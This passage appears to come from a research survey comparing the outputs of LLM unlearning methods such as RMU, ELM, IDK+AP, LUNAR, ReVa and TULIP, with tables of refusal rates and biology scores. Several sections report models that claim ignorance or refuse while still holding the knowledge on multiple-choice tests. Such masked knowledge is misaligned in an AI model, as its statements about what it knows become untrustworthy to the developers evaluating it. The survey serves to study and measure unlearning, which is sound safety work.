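A model trained without the relevant texts would show whether real ignorance also produces fluent text. O'Brien and colleagues built such models for hazardous biology, but tested them only by the probabilities they gave to answer options, which doesn't show how they write. To check whether unfamiliarity with the format explained the low scores, they gave the models extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. The unfiltered model's score on a hard subset of WMDP rose from 43.6% to 45.6%, and the filtered model's rose from 33.9% to 35.8%, so the gap between them remained. They attribute the gap to genuine ignorance.

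Free-text answers are available for ordinary medicine, a harmless substitute for hazardous topics. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch and filtered medical content in three ways. One version dropped whole documents that a classifier labelled as medical. Another let the model read medical tokens but didn't train it to predict them. The third replaced those tokens with a placeholder. They then trained the largest models to chat and asked them health questions that people often type into search engines. A language model judged whether each answer was relevant, factually correct and in fluent English.

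Filtering tokens reduced the correctness of the answers by a factor of 10 according to the paper's text, and by up to 20 according to a figure caption. It reduced relevance and fluency by a factor of 3 or 4. Filtering out whole documents reduced all three less. On general instructions, all the filtered models scored nearly as well as the unfiltered one, so they could still write English in general but wrote it poorly about medicine.

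Rathi and Radford's measurements suggest why. On medical text, their largest model with placeholders predicted only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, while the model with dropped documents matched one trained with about 1/30. Fluency is partly knowledge of which words go together in a subject, and in medicine the token-filtered models had about as much of that knowledge as a tiny model would.

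Rathi and Radford print answers to five randomly chosen questions. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models treated a cold as a matter of temperature, and the one trained with placeholders described it as "a lack of heat". For lung cancer, the same model recommended regular lung cleaning. Another fell into a loop: "The most common cause of lung cancer is lung cancer". A question about correcting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, drew general remarks about therapy and a healthier lifestyle. None of the 15 answers from filtered models includes an admission of ignorance.

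ELM does resemble the filtered models, which never learned the subject, in one kind of mistake. When they lack a word's technical meaning, both use its everyday meaning instead. The filtered models treat a cold as cold weather, while ELM treats a virus as a computer virus and relapsing after treatment as relapsing into drink.

ELM differs from the filtered models in other respects. The filtered models try to answer the question and produce confident inventions or repetition, without calling the topic dangerous or proposing a more cheerful one. ELM's readable digressions therefore depart from the standard of the retrained reference model, though they are probably less likely to mislead a user than invented advice about lungs.

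The evidence from filtered models has limits. Small models easily fall into repetition, and a larger model might write more fluently about a subject filtered out of its training data. Chat training also teaches a model to give an answer, which could explain why none of these models responded that it didn't know. The placeholder version was also trained on sentences with gaps where tokens had been filtered out, so it differs from a person or model that had never read about medicine.

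### Ignorance or trained avoidance

An ELM model may change the subject because it lacks the knowledge to answer or because it has learned to avoid the topic. Asked about vaccine development, one model made a meaningless guess about the viruses, then added, "This sounds too dangerous to pursue". The model must have recognized something about the topic to write this.

However, a model can recognize a topic without knowing much about it, perhaps because the vocabulary is unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford found that linear probes could separate medical tokens from others almost as well in filtered models as in the unfiltered one. In models trained with token filtering, the probes were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. So ELM's changes of subject are compatible with real ignorance.

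Other tests of ELM suggest that the knowledge is missing. Linear probes at every layer of Zephyr-7B identified the right answers to WMDP questions at close to chance. An automated search for prompts that would make ELM models write about the erased subject found none in over 5,000 steps, though it succeeded on the original models within 200. Both tests failed to find the knowledge, but a better probe or search could still find some.

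Gandikota and colleagues also trained an ELM model further on the forget texts. Its biology score rose from 29.7% to 42.2%, still well below the original 64.4%. The rise is hard to interpret because the texts themselves teach biology. When Rathi and Radford trained their models further on medical text, an RMU model improved steeply within a few steps, while the filtered models improved gradually. A steep rise suggests that the model still had the knowledge, and a gradual one suggests that it is learning it for the first time. The ELM model's final score doesn't show whether its rise was steep or gradual.

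O'Brien and colleagues also separated ignorance from avoidance more directly, by giving models a passage that contained the answer to each question. The filtered models did well, because they lacked only the facts and could still use a passage that supplied them. Models treated with circuit breaking, which trains the activations on forget texts to point at right angles to their original direction, did badly even with the answer in the prompt. In the baking example, a model trained on no text about bread could use a paragraph on yeast to explain why dough rises. An ELM model would probably change the subject, since its fluency training consists of passages on the erased subject followed by a change of topic. By this test, some of ELM's apparent ignorance is likely to be avoidance, even if it has also lost some knowledge.

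## Refusals and admissions of ignorance

When an ELM model changes the subject, the user can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is avoiding the topic. A developer can instead train a model to decline openly, either by refusing or by saying it doesn't know. A refusal such as "I can't discuss bread" is accurate however much the model knows about bread, because it only describes what the model will do. An admission of ignorance such as "I don't know why dough has to rest" is a claim about the model's knowledge and can be false. If the model writes this but still picks the right answer on a multiple-choice test, its knowledge is masked.

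### Fine-tuning on "I don't know" replies

The most direct method replaces each answer in the forget set with a rejection drawn at random from a list, then fine-tunes the model on these replacements. Yuan and colleagues used a list of 100 rejections. When they asked two models trained this way for the titles of books by an invented author, one replied "I'm not well-versed in that subject" and the other "I can't provide insights into that subject". The first is an admission of ignorance and the second could be a refusal, but they are interchangeable in training.

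With an ordinary retain loss, this method makes a model reject almost everything. After it had forgotten 5% of the TOFU authors, its answers about the other authors had a word overlap of only 0.01 with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the tokens of those correct answers had an average probability of 0.74. Both figures are possible because each token's probability is calculated as if the model had already written the correct tokens before it. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95. If training lowers only the first token's probability to 0.01, the average falls only to 0.90, but the model almost always starts with something else, such as "I'm not sure".

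Yuan and colleagues attribute the excessive rejections to the retain loss, which supports the right answer but doesn't directly penalize a rejection. Their method, IDK+AP, adds an answer-preservation loss that does both. For a retained question with the right answer y and a random rejection y′, it is

AP loss = (1/β) · log(1 + (p(y′)/p(y))^β).

The gradient of this loss lowers p(y′), the probability of the rejection, and raises p(y), the probability of the right answer, with a weight of 1 / (1 + (p(y)/p(y′))^β). With β set to 0.1, the weight is about 0.05 when the right answer is 10¹³ times as likely as the rejection, and it rises to 0.5 when the two are equally likely. Ratios as large as 10¹³ are normal for whole answers. The loss therefore pushes harder as the rejection becomes more likely relative to the right answer. With this loss, the overlap on retained authors was 0.76 instead of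 0.01, and the overlap on forgotten authors stayed low, at 0.03.

The protection covers only the kinds of knowledge represented in the retain set. When Yuan and colleagues made the model forget the authors in batches of 10%, it continued to answer questions about the remaining authors, but it lost general knowledge once few authors were left. Adding unrelated instruction data to the retain set largely prevented this loss.

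IDK+AP also leaves much of the forgotten material in place. In the run that removed 10% of the authors at once, the replies' overlap with the forgotten answers was 0.04, but the model still gave the tokens in those answers an average probability of 0.70. The maximum-entropy method reduced that probability to 0.01. Training a model to produce a rejection has to change how the reply begins, but nothing in the loss directly targets the facts that would have come later. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* that models trained to prefer "I don't know" replies still held much of the knowledge.

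The method needs an extra step for hazardous biology, because the forget set consists of papers rather than questions. Gu and colleagues had a language model write questions from the papers, aiming for about 10,000, and paired them with ten fixed replies such as "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism." They call the method IDK ("I don't know"), but this reply is a refusal. They describe the training as ordinary fine-tuning on refusals and general questions and don't mention the answer-preservation (AP) loss, so their IDK+AP model may differ from the original method.

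### Moving activations toward a refusal

LUNAR, which Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *LUNAR*, doesn't train on written refusals. It uses the fact that a chat model already declines some prompts, and moves the activations of forget questions toward those of such prompts. The shift is a difference between two averages:

r = mean activation on reference prompts − mean activation on forget prompts

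Training aims to shift each activation a of a forget prompt to a + r and to leave the activations of retain prompts unchanged. It changes only the last weight matrix in the MLP block of one layer. Because this matrix acts linearly, finding the best weights is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, but Shen and colleagues use ordinary gradient training because it takes less computation.

RMU sends every token's activation to the same point, but LUNAR shifts every activation by the same amount, which preserves the differences between prompts. For example, adding (3, 3) to the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives the targets (4, 3) and (3, 4). This may be why LUNAR's replies can refer to the question. Asked for the date of a contract between two invented companies, the LUNAR model replied that it could not determine the date and named both companies. A retrained reference model gave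 a wrong date, and a model trained with DPO wrote "I'm not sure what you're asking."

The developer's choice of reference prompts determines which existing behaviour the model draws on. Shen and colleagues tried harmful requests, which the model refuses, and 200 questions about imaginary countries, creatures and laws, which it answers by saying it doesn't know. Both worked on well-known facts from the original training data, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. Harmful requests worked better for facts learned through later fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues observe that fine-tuned models are often worse at admitting ignorance.

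However, the wording of a reply may not match the behaviour behind it. Shen and colleagues choose the layer at which replies most resemble an apology for lacking the information and least resemble a warning about harm. If the reference prompts are harmful requests, the model's internal state has moved toward the one it has when refusing, even though its reply reads more like an admission of ignorance.

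The refusal quality score measures how similar a reply is to a set of good refusals. With Llama-2-7B on the contract data, LUNAR scored 0.68 and DPO 0.52. Methods that answered with an invented date still scored about 0.35, so a score near that level doesn't indicate a refusal.

LUNAR has been much less effective on hazardous knowledge. In *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026), applying LUNAR to Zephyr-7B lowered its WMDP biology score only from 64.7% to 55.3%, so the model kept about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. One of LUNAR's developers worked on this comparison, so a careless implementation is an unlikely explanation. But RMU lowered the score only to 45.2% in the same experiments, while other groups report scores near 30%, so the settings may have been too weak for both methods.

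On TOFU, Kim and colleagues asked a LUNAR model for the name of a geology author, and it replied, "The author's name is not provided." This is neither a clear refusal nor a clear admission of ignorance, because it suggests that the question left something out. Kim and colleagues think such replies depart from the goal of behaving like a model that never saw the data. Others use the same goal to defend invented answers.

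### Giving RMU a meaningful target

After RMU, the upper layers receive activations that training never linked to any particular reply. ReVa (Refusal-Vector Alignment), Gu and colleagues' method, instead moves those activations to a state that already leads to "I don't know".

The method starts with an RMU model and 20 questions that no model could answer, such as how many neurons a particular man named John Smith has in his brain. The prompt instructs the model to admit when it doesn't know. The method averages the activations at the last token before the reply over the 20 questions, giving one vector r for each layer. Training then uses RMU's forget loss with r in place of the random vector u, so the target for each activation is c·r.

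The best results came from layer 18, well above layer 7, where RMU acts. The retain loss has a weight of 1,200, as in RMU, and c is 0.8. Training takes at most 150 steps, or about six minutes on two graphics processors, compared with three and a half hours for IDK+AP. ReVa hardly changes the rejection rate unless RMU is applied first.

RMU+IDK is a simpler combination, in which the developer fine-tunes an RMU model on written refusals. In both cases, RMU is supposed to remove the knowledge before the second step teaches the model how to reply.

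### How often the models decline, and for how long

Gu and colleagues compared nine existing methods, as well as RMU+IDK and ReVa. Of the nine, five use forms of gradient ascent, three scramble the model's activations or predictions (RMU, its variant BLUR, and maximum entropy), and one is IDK+AP. They turned about 1,200 WMDP biology questions into open-ended questions and asked each one with two prompts, one of which told the model to refuse if it was unsure.

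If the model declined, they asked, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" They counted "Yes" or another refusal as consistent. The table gives the rates for Zephyr-7B:

| Model | Declined at first | Declined in both rounds | Share of first refusals kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% | 14% |
| BLUR | 8.8% | 6.6% | 76% |
| Maximum entropy | 3.6% | 3.1% | 87% |
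| RMU + IDK | 63.4% | 26.2% | 41% |
| RMU + ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% | 75% |
| BLUR + ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% | 98% |

RMU brings the multiple-choice score close to chance but doesn't teach the model to admit ignorance. Both additions to RMU raise the first-round refusal rate above 60%, and they differ mainly in how often the model keeps refusing when asked a second question. The ReVa model scored 30.6% on the multiple-choice questions, so most of its admissions of ignorance are probably true.

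The follow-up question suits ReVa better than RMU+IDK. Gu and colleagues built ReVa from replies such as "I don't know", and "Yes" is the natural answer when someone then asks whether the model is sure. They trained the IDK models on replies such as "I cannot provide information". A model that gives this kind of reply hasn't said that it doesn't know, so it could truthfully answer "No" and still count as inconsistent. Some of the gap between 41% and 75% may come from this difference in wording. A model that answers "Yes" to everything would also score well, and the test doesn't check whether a model that answers "No" can supply the missing information.

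A longer test of ReVa avoids the yes-or-no format by rephrasing the question in each round. The rejection rate fell from 64.0% in the first round to 51.5%, 41.2%, 31.8% and 25.5% in the next four. Each drop was about a fifth of the previous rate, with no sign of levelling off. ReVa seems to have little hazardous knowledge left, so many of the later answers are probably made up. Gu and colleagues ran this test only on ReVa, so it doesn't show whether RMU+IDK's rejection rate would fall faster.

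The refusal counts come from software that looks for phrases such as "I don't know" and single words such as "sorry" and "unclear", so a sentence stating that a disease has unclear causes could count as a refusal. In a check of 4,000 replies against a language model's judgment, 87.6% of the replies the software had flagged were refusals, and it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the replies that were not. This error rate is higher than the rejection rates of the original and RMU models, so the difference between 1.9% and 1.4% is not meaningful. The error is far too small to explain the rates above 60%. A greater limitation is that all the tests of forgetting use WMDP, and the main comparison uses one model.

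The results for IDK+AP, the method that masked knowledge on Zephyr-7B, show why the rejection rate needs a separate test of knowledge. After IDK+AP training, Gu and colleagues' second model, which is inconsistently labelled, declined 15.0% of questions at first and kept only 35% of those refusals. Its multiple-choice score was 70.7%, compared with 71.1% before training, so it had lost almost none of the knowledge that the test measures.

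Gu and colleagues call these refusals "shallow and deceptive". "Shallow" fits the evidence well, but whether "deceptive" does depends on the reply. "I cannot provide information about biological weapons" is not a false statement from a model that has such information. It becomes misleading only if a developer presents the refusal rate as evidence of forgetting.

### "I don't know" as a multiple-choice option

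Gu and colleagues also added "I don't know" to the multiple-choice questions as a fifth option, E. Models trained with gradient ascent chose it far more often than the others. To check whether this was an admission of ignorance, the researchers replaced the text of E with an irrelevant sentence, such as "I like the weather in California". A model that had chosen E for its meaning should then avoid it.

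The gradient-ascent models chose an irrelevant sentence about as often as they chose "I don't know". After unlearning with NPO, the second model chose "I don't know" 71.0% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 71.1% of the time. The original model chose them 12.1% and 2.4% of the time, so it was responding to the meaning of the option.

One result suggests that some models respond to the letter itself. A variant called NPO+SAM probably wrote "E" whenever that was an available label. It chose the fifth option 57.14% of the time, or four-sevenths, and four of the seven question formats used by Gu and colleagues label that option with a capital E. The other three use a lowercase letter or a word such as "mu". The standard deviation between formats, 49.49 percentage points, also matches a model that always chose the fifth option in four formats and never in the other three.

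A further test on Zephyr-7B shuffled the position of the added option. NPO then chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence about the weather 17.7% of the time, both close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. RMU's rates were similar, at 18.3% and 15.5%. Even IDK+AP chose "I don't know" only slightly more often than the irrelevant sentence, at 22.4% against 19.6%. It is odd that a model with so much remaining knowledge would choose the irrelevant sentence this often. One possible reason is that fine-tuning had damaged its ability to follow instructions, which it did only 26.6% of the time.

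ReVa doesn't solve this problem. The model declined 60.9% of open questions, but when "I don't know" was always option E, it chose that option in only 7.2% of multiple-choice questions according to one table and 3.2% according to another. Its admissions of ignorance are largely limited to open questions, even though its near-chance score suggests that it lacks the knowledge to answer in either format.

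### Separate training for forgetting and refusal

In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) train a model to forget and to refuse at the same time, using a different loss for each. Their method, Forget-Aware Self-Distillation, is for multimodal models, which process images as well as text. They tested it on photographs and biographies of invented people.

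The knowledge loss is a form of NPO that covers only the tokens containing the forgotten fact. In "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", it lowers the probability of "Jasper Norwood". The refusal loss uses a frozen copy of the original model with a prompt stating that the information is unavailable. The model in training generates a reply and learns to match the frozen copy's probabilities at each token. Since the frozen copy could still complete the name once part of it appears, the software first removes the name's tokens from those probabilities. A third loss preserves answers about other people.

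The experiments on Qwen3-VL-8B removed these parts one at a time. In the forced-choice test, the model had to pick one of four options and could not decline. A language model rated the quality of open-ended refusals, with 5 as the best score.

| Version | Forced-choice accuracy | Refusal quality |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 15.8% | 4.42 |
| Without the knowledge loss | 50.0% | 4.10 |
| Without the refusal loss | 58.3% | 1.09 |
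| Without removing the name's tokens | 21.7% | 4.50 |

Without the knowledge loss, the model still declined well but could often identify the right answer, so its knowledge was again masked. In the next row, the refusal loss was removed and the knowledge loss kept, yet accuracy was 58.3%, close to the original model's 61.7% on the ordinary multiple-choice test. Forgetting therefore depended on both losses, which fits less well with the idea that they have separate functions. Chen and colleagues don't explain why, but the refusal loss may disturb how the model uses its knowledge as well as its wording.

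With the full method, the model scored 15.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The reported percentages fit a set of 120 questions, on which guessing would produce a score this low only about once in a hundred tries. The low score probably came from the order of the options, because accuracy averaged 27.7% when Chen and colleagues moved them through all four positions. It could also mean that the model still recognizes the right answer and avoids it. A separate test set gives more reason to doubt that the model forgot the material, because accuracy there fell only from 60.8% to 40.0%.

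To use the method on hazardous biology, a developer would have to mark the tokens that contain the forbidden fact. This is hard because technical knowledge depends less on names than fiction does, which also makes the Harry Potter method hard to apply to biology.

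## Comparing the outputs of different methods

Most of the answers described so far come from separate papers, in which researchers asked different models different questions, so a strange answer may be due as much to the model or the question as to the unlearning method. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by asking one model the same questions after several kinds of unlearning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU, made copies of it forget 5% of the invented authors, and asked each copy for the full name of a geology author born in Karachi on a certain date.

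### One question, seven models

The table shows the names that the models gave for this author and for two others. TULIP is Kim and colleagues' own method.

| Model | Born in Karachi | Born in Tokyo | Born in Cape Town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (true name) | Hina Ameen | Takashi Nakamura | Raven Marais |
| Retrained reference | Anaya Jehangir | Hiroshi Saito | Sara van Dyke |
| TULIP | Anaya Jehangir | Hiroshi Saito | Raymond Hermanus van Dyke |
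| LUNAR | "not provided" | Takashi | Author1 |
| GradDiff | Hinaameer Ameen | Tsukasa Hojoki | Raymond William Coeter |
| NPO | HinaAmeen | Hiroshi Saito | Mandela |
| SimNPO | Hina Ameen | Hiroshi Saito | Salomon |
| RMU | Hina Ameen | Takashi Nakamura, then nonsense | Raven Marais, then another name |

On the Karachi question, the reference model and TULIP produced the same invented name. GradDiff and NPO gave mangled forms of the true name, and SimNPO and RMU gave it correctly. Kim and colleagues point out that GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO suppress only the tokens of the original answer, so a model can still give the name if its answer begins differently. SimNPO's answer, for example, restated the question before naming Hina Ameen. The missing space in "HinaAmeen" may have a similar cause. Many tokenizers use different tokens for a word with and without a space before it, so training that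 penalizes one token can have almost no effect on the other.

The methods rank differently on the Tokyo question. NPO and SimNPO, which had revealed the geology author's name, gave the same answer as the reference model, "Hiroshi Saito". This is probably just this model's most likely name for a Japanese author when it can't produce the right one. LUNAR, which had not revealed the geology author's name, revealed this author's first name. For the Cape Town author, LUNAR produced a placeholder rather than a refusal or a believable invented name.

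RMU's answer about the Tokyo author matches the original answer word for word until just after the true name. It then gives variants of the name and phrases such as "And That's One More Time", and ends in strings of digits. A reader would call this gibberish, and it would score poorly on fluency, but it includes the name the model was supposed to forget. Incoherent text is therefore evidence of forgetting only if someone has also checked that it doesn't contain the right answer.

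Kim and colleagues' main score for forgetting compares the probabilities that the unlearned model and the reference model give to prepared right and wrong answers, so it can't detect differences in what the models write. The score is the p-value of a test for a difference between these probabilities, and a value near 1 means that the test found almost no difference. TULIP averaged 0.89 over three runs, LUNAR 0.54, NPO 0.24 and RMU 0.14. LUNAR came second although none of its three printed answers resembles the reference model's.

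### How TULIP arrives at a plausible wrong name

TULIP is based on an experiment with two models, one trained on all the TOFU authors and the other on only those to be kept. Given the earlier tokens of a forgotten answer, the second model predicted the next token correctly 61% of the time. When Kim and colleagues replaced a single vector in it, the activation at the last position, with the first model's activation from the same layer, its accuracy rose to 100%.

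The swap often worked before the last layer, and the layer at which it began to work varied widely from token to token. From that layer on, even a model that never learned the fact can turn the activation into the right word. Success at the last layer alone would be unsurprising, because little computation remains after it. Kim and colleagues conclude that unlearning should change how the activation forms and leave the later layers unchanged.

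A developer normally has no retrained model to use for this test. TULIP therefore applies the model's final conversion into logits directly to the activation at each layer, a technique known as the logit lens. It finds the earliest layer from which the right token stays on top, and minimizes this loss there:

forget loss = (h·w / (‖h‖ ‖w‖))²

Here h is the normalized activation and w is the vector that the model uses to compute the correct token's logit. The loss is the squared cosine of the angle between them, so it reaches its minimum of zero when they are perpendicular, which makes the correct token's logit at this layer zero too. Gradient ascent would keep lowering the logit, but lowering it further would not reduce TULIP's loss.

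Suppose the right name has a logit of 9 and two other names have logits of 6 and 5. If training lowers the right name's logit to 0 and hardly affects the others, the name with a logit of 6 gets about 73% of the probability and the name with a logit of 5 gets about 27%. The model then writes the first of these in an ordinary sentence. The reference model may well rank the remaining names in the same order, since it had the same original training and the same retained authors. This would explain why the two models agreed on Anaya Jehangir.

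Facts about made-up people are a much narrower target than a hazardous field, because training can target the tokens of a single correct name. TULIP lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 64.7% to 37.0%, so the model kept about 30% of its advantage over guessing. The answers Kim and colleagues print are all about TOFU's fictional authors, so they don't show whether TULIP would also make a model give plausible but made-up answers about biology.

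The choice of settings and retain texts may explain RMU's weak result in the same test. The reported search for settings covered only layers 20 to 25, with the scale c no higher than 7, which Dang and colleagues' results suggest is too small for such late layers. Kim and colleagues also chose retain texts close in subject to the forget texts, which makes the test harder but suits RMU badly.

### Where reverse perplexity fails

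A comparison of whole methods needs a measure that works on thousands of answers. Gandikota and colleagues had each model write up to 500 tokens in reply to WMDP questions, then used Llama3.1-8B to compute the perplexity of the text. The results for four models, with the biology scores alongside, are:

| Model | Original, reverse perplexity | RMU, reverse perplexity | ELM, reverse perplexity | RMU, biology score | ELM, biology score |
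|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 6.0 | 24.8 | 10.9 | 30.5% | 29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.5 | 29.9 | 15.3 | 33.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 9.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 49.4% | 33.3% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 3.6 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 46.2% | 32.2% |

On Zephyr-7B, RMU's text has higher perplexity (is harder to predict) than ELM's, which is consistent with the printed answers. The same is true on Mistral-7B, but there RMU also lowered MMLU accuracy to 27.1%, close to chance, so its text was probably bad on every subject. On the two Llama models, RMU's text has the lowest perplexity of any method.

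Repetition can produce such a result. Suppose a 500-token answer begins with 100 tokens of pure noise, and that the second model gives each of them a probability of 0.001. The other 400 tokens are copies of a single word, each with a probability of 0.98. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 6.91 and 0.02, so the perplexity is

exp((100 × 6.91 + 400 × 0.02) / 500) = exp(1.40) ≈ 4.0.

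The noise alone would have a perplexity of 1,000. The repeated word lowers the perplexity of the whole answer to about the RMU figure for Llama3-8B, although none of it is readable.

One of Gandikota and colleagues' own experiments suggests that this happens in practice. They replaced parts of ELM's training on Zephyr-7B with random material, and one of the resulting models answered a question with "crefactor, 2 crefactor, 3 crefactor" and so on. That model's reverse perplexity was 9.5, better than the full method's 11.0 in the same comparison. Another version, trained without the erase loss, scored 2.7, compared with 6.0 for the original model, but had forgotten no biology. Training on more uniform text can evidently lower the measure too.

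Incomplete forgetting is the other likely cause. After RMU, Llama3-8B kept more than half of its advantage over guessing on the biology questions. A model that retains knowledge of the subject can write about it normally, so its perplexity should stay near the original's. This fits Llama3-8B-Instruct, where perplexity was 3.6 before RMU and 3.0 after, and the model could still hold a conversation almost as well as before. Incomplete forgetting doesn't explain the drop from 9.1 to 4.1 on Llama3-8B, where RMU also did serious general damage. Repetition seems more likely there, but confirming it would require the answers themselves or a count of their repeated tokens.

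A judge can catch repetition if its instructions mention repetition. *BLADE* uses a language model as the judge and tells it to give 0 for gibberish, repetition loops or garbled tokens, 1 for understandable text that is awkward, truncated or repetitive, and 2 for natural writing. It uses this scale for questions that the unlearned model should still be able to answer, but the same instructions would suit questions from the forget set.

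### Recognizing an unlearned model by its text

Fluency scores reduce an answer to one number and may miss changes that a reader or a program could learn to notice. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell whether an answer came from an original model or from an unlearned version of it. They tested RMU and NPO on four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, a text encoder turned each answer into a vector, and a small two-layer network classified it. Half of the training questions came from WMDP and half from MMLU. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

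NPO was easy to recognize. On Zephyr-7B, the classifier identified 99–100% of the answers correctly, whether the questions came from WMDP, MMLU or UltraChat, a collection of chat prompts. This agrees with the general damage that Gu and colleagues found in their NPO version of the same model, since damage to every answer would be recognizable whatever the subject of the question.

RMU's effect depends much more on the question. Chen and colleagues compared the perplexity of text from Yi-34B before and after RMU, this time using GPT-2 as the second model. The two sets of answers differed clearly on WMDP questions but only subtly on MMLU questions. The classifier nevertheless recognized answers from Yi-34B about 94% of the time on WMDP and 96% on MMLU, so it must have used features that perplexity doesn't capture. In one example, the unlearned model answered a question about clustering algorithms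 correctly and gave a reasonable explanation.

For the other models, ordinary answers were weaker evidence of unlearning. Wizwand's leaderboard *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)* lists how accurately a classifier could tell the unlearned model's answers from the original's: 78.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, 76.9% for Qwen2.5-14B and only 53.7% for Zephyr-7B. RMU therefore leaves Zephyr-7B's answers to ordinary questions almost indistinguishable from the original model's, as a developer would want. Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of over 90% for prompts unrelated to the forgotten topic, but the classifier doesn't reach this on every model's text. For RMU, it generally does when it sees the model's final activations instead.

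The classifier's accuracy also depends on the questions used in training. Papernotes reports that a classifier trained only on WMDP answers from LLaMA-3.1-8B was 95.5% accurate on WMDP but 51.8% accurate on MMLU. Training on answers from both gave accuracies of 93.2% and 78.9%. The signs of RMU in answers about hazardous topics, presumably mostly incoherence, are therefore of little use for detecting it in ordinary answers. Those carry other traces, which the classifier has to learn separately.

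Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to detect. The evidence for this is thin, since the 14-billion-parameter model was slightly harder to detect from its MMLU answers than the 8-billion-parameter one. The four models also come from different families, and RMU needs different settings for each. High detection accuracy does not mean that the text is bad, because a classifier could rely on something as harmless as a preference for shorter sentences. On the forgotten topic, this test would detect even perfect unlearning, since a model that had never learned the subject would also answer differently from the original.

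### Completions that turn into jokes or blanks

*OBLIVIATE* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with several others by having the models complete the same sentences. The method uses GPT-4o to list words that belong to the subject to be forgotten, then trains the target model toward its own predictions with those words removed. Two further losses are meant to keep the text fluent and preserve general facts.

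One prompt requires the model to name the gift that freed Dobby, the house-elf in the Harry Potter novels. The correct answer is a sock. Eldan and Russinovich's model wrote of a magical amulet from a sorceress, and the OBLIVIATE model of "a large sum of money from a wealthy donor". ELM produced an excited remark about a magical book, followed by hashtags that included the name of the series. None of the three gave the right answer, but neither did the original model, which named Harry Potter as the giver and "sovereignty" as the gift. The example is useful for comparing styles of substitution, but it can't show that any method removed this fact.

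The next comparison uses a sentence about computer security. The original model continued it with technical advice, and RMU wrote grammatical but repetitive sentences. ELM called the topic dangerous, proposed a more enjoyable one, named a sexual activity and ended with a string of usernames. Xu and colleagues describe this as replacing harmful prompts with other harmful content. ELM's continuation is crude and unsuitable for a product, but it wouldn't help anyone attack a computer. It looks like a by-product of ELM's fluency training, which encourages a change of subject.

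The OBLIVIATE model returned nothing. A blank answer fits none of the five kinds described at the start, because it contains no text to be incoherent, repetitive or false. It can't mislead a reader about computer security, but the reader can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, is refusing or has malfunctioned. Xu and colleagues present the blank as a sign of complete unlearning, yet in a table note they attribute blanks to "model refusal or filtering". They also acknowledge that gibberish and blanks fall short of their standard for fluency. One possible cause of the blanks is that training removes a subject's vocabulary but leaves the token that ends an answer alone, so ending the answer at once may become the most likely choice.

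The blanks depend on particular words. The model replied normally when asked how to build a computer at home, but returned a blank when "virus" was added after "computer". It also returned a blank for a sentence about a book on engineering leadership by Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented TOFU author. When the author's name was removed, the model completed the sentence normally, with a phrase about a framework for engineering leaders. The model can therefore still answer harmless questions, but a word filter would behave in much the same way. OBLIVIATE also lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score on the multiple-choice test to 26.9%, which is better evidence of forgetting.

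For the same sentence about the book, the retrained reference model wrote that the author gives practical guidance to aspiring engineering leaders. Xu and colleagues count this as related knowledge and conclude that the reference model is not a strict gold standard. But the prompt included the book's title, which contains the words "Engineering Leadership", so anyone could have guessed this. By the traditional standard, an unlearned model should make the same kind of guess rather than leave a blank.

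Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate fluency from 1 to 5. On Zephyr-7B with WMDP, the original model averaged 2.97, RMU 2.92, ELM 2.99 and OBLIVIATE 3.00, each with a variance close to 2. Uniformly random ratings would have a mean of 3 and a variance of 2, so these scores give no evidence that GPT-4o could distinguish the four. Reverse perplexity, however, clearly separated RMU from ELM on the same model. Only gradient ascent and training on random labels received clearly different ratings from GPT-4o, both getting the lowest possible score.

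In all these side-by-side comparisons, the developers of one method chose which answers to print and usually tuned the competing methods. This tuning can change the results greatly, as NPO on Zephyr-7B shows. Xu and colleagues' version scored 57.9% on MMLU and 63.5% on biology, where the original model scored 64.4%, so training had barely changed it. Kim and colleagues' version scored 48.4% on MMLU and 50.2% on biology, and Gu and colleagues' version could no longer follow instructions. An answer labelled "NPO" could therefore be anything from a normal reply to a repeated token. The comparison of RMU and ELM on Zephyr-7B is less affected by this problem, because Gandikota and colleagues used the RMU model that Li and colleagues had tuned and published.

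## Which design choices produce which outputs

Unlearning methods differ in many ways at once, so comparing their answers can't show which design choice caused a difference. ELM and RMU, for example, have different targets, measure their losses at different points in the network and limit changes to the weights differently. Experiments that change one choice and keep the rest fixed give better evidence, but there are few of them, and most report test scores rather than the kind of answer the model gives.

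### Whether training specifies a replacement

The most detailed experiments of this kind are on ELM. Gandikota and colleagues trained versions of it on Zephyr-7B, each with one loss removed or with random material in place of the usual training target:

| Version | Biology score | MMLU | MT-Bench | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELM | 29.7% | 56.6% | 7.1 | 11.0 |
| No fluency loss | 27.6% | 55.7% | 6.6 | 29.8 |
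| Random WikiText as fluency data | 29.8% | 56.6% | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Random erase target | 57.9% | 57.8% | 7.0 | 10.9 |
| Random erase target and fluency data | 51.3% | 58.4% | 6.7 | 9.5 |
| No erase loss | 64.8% | 58.0% | 6.9 | 2.7 |
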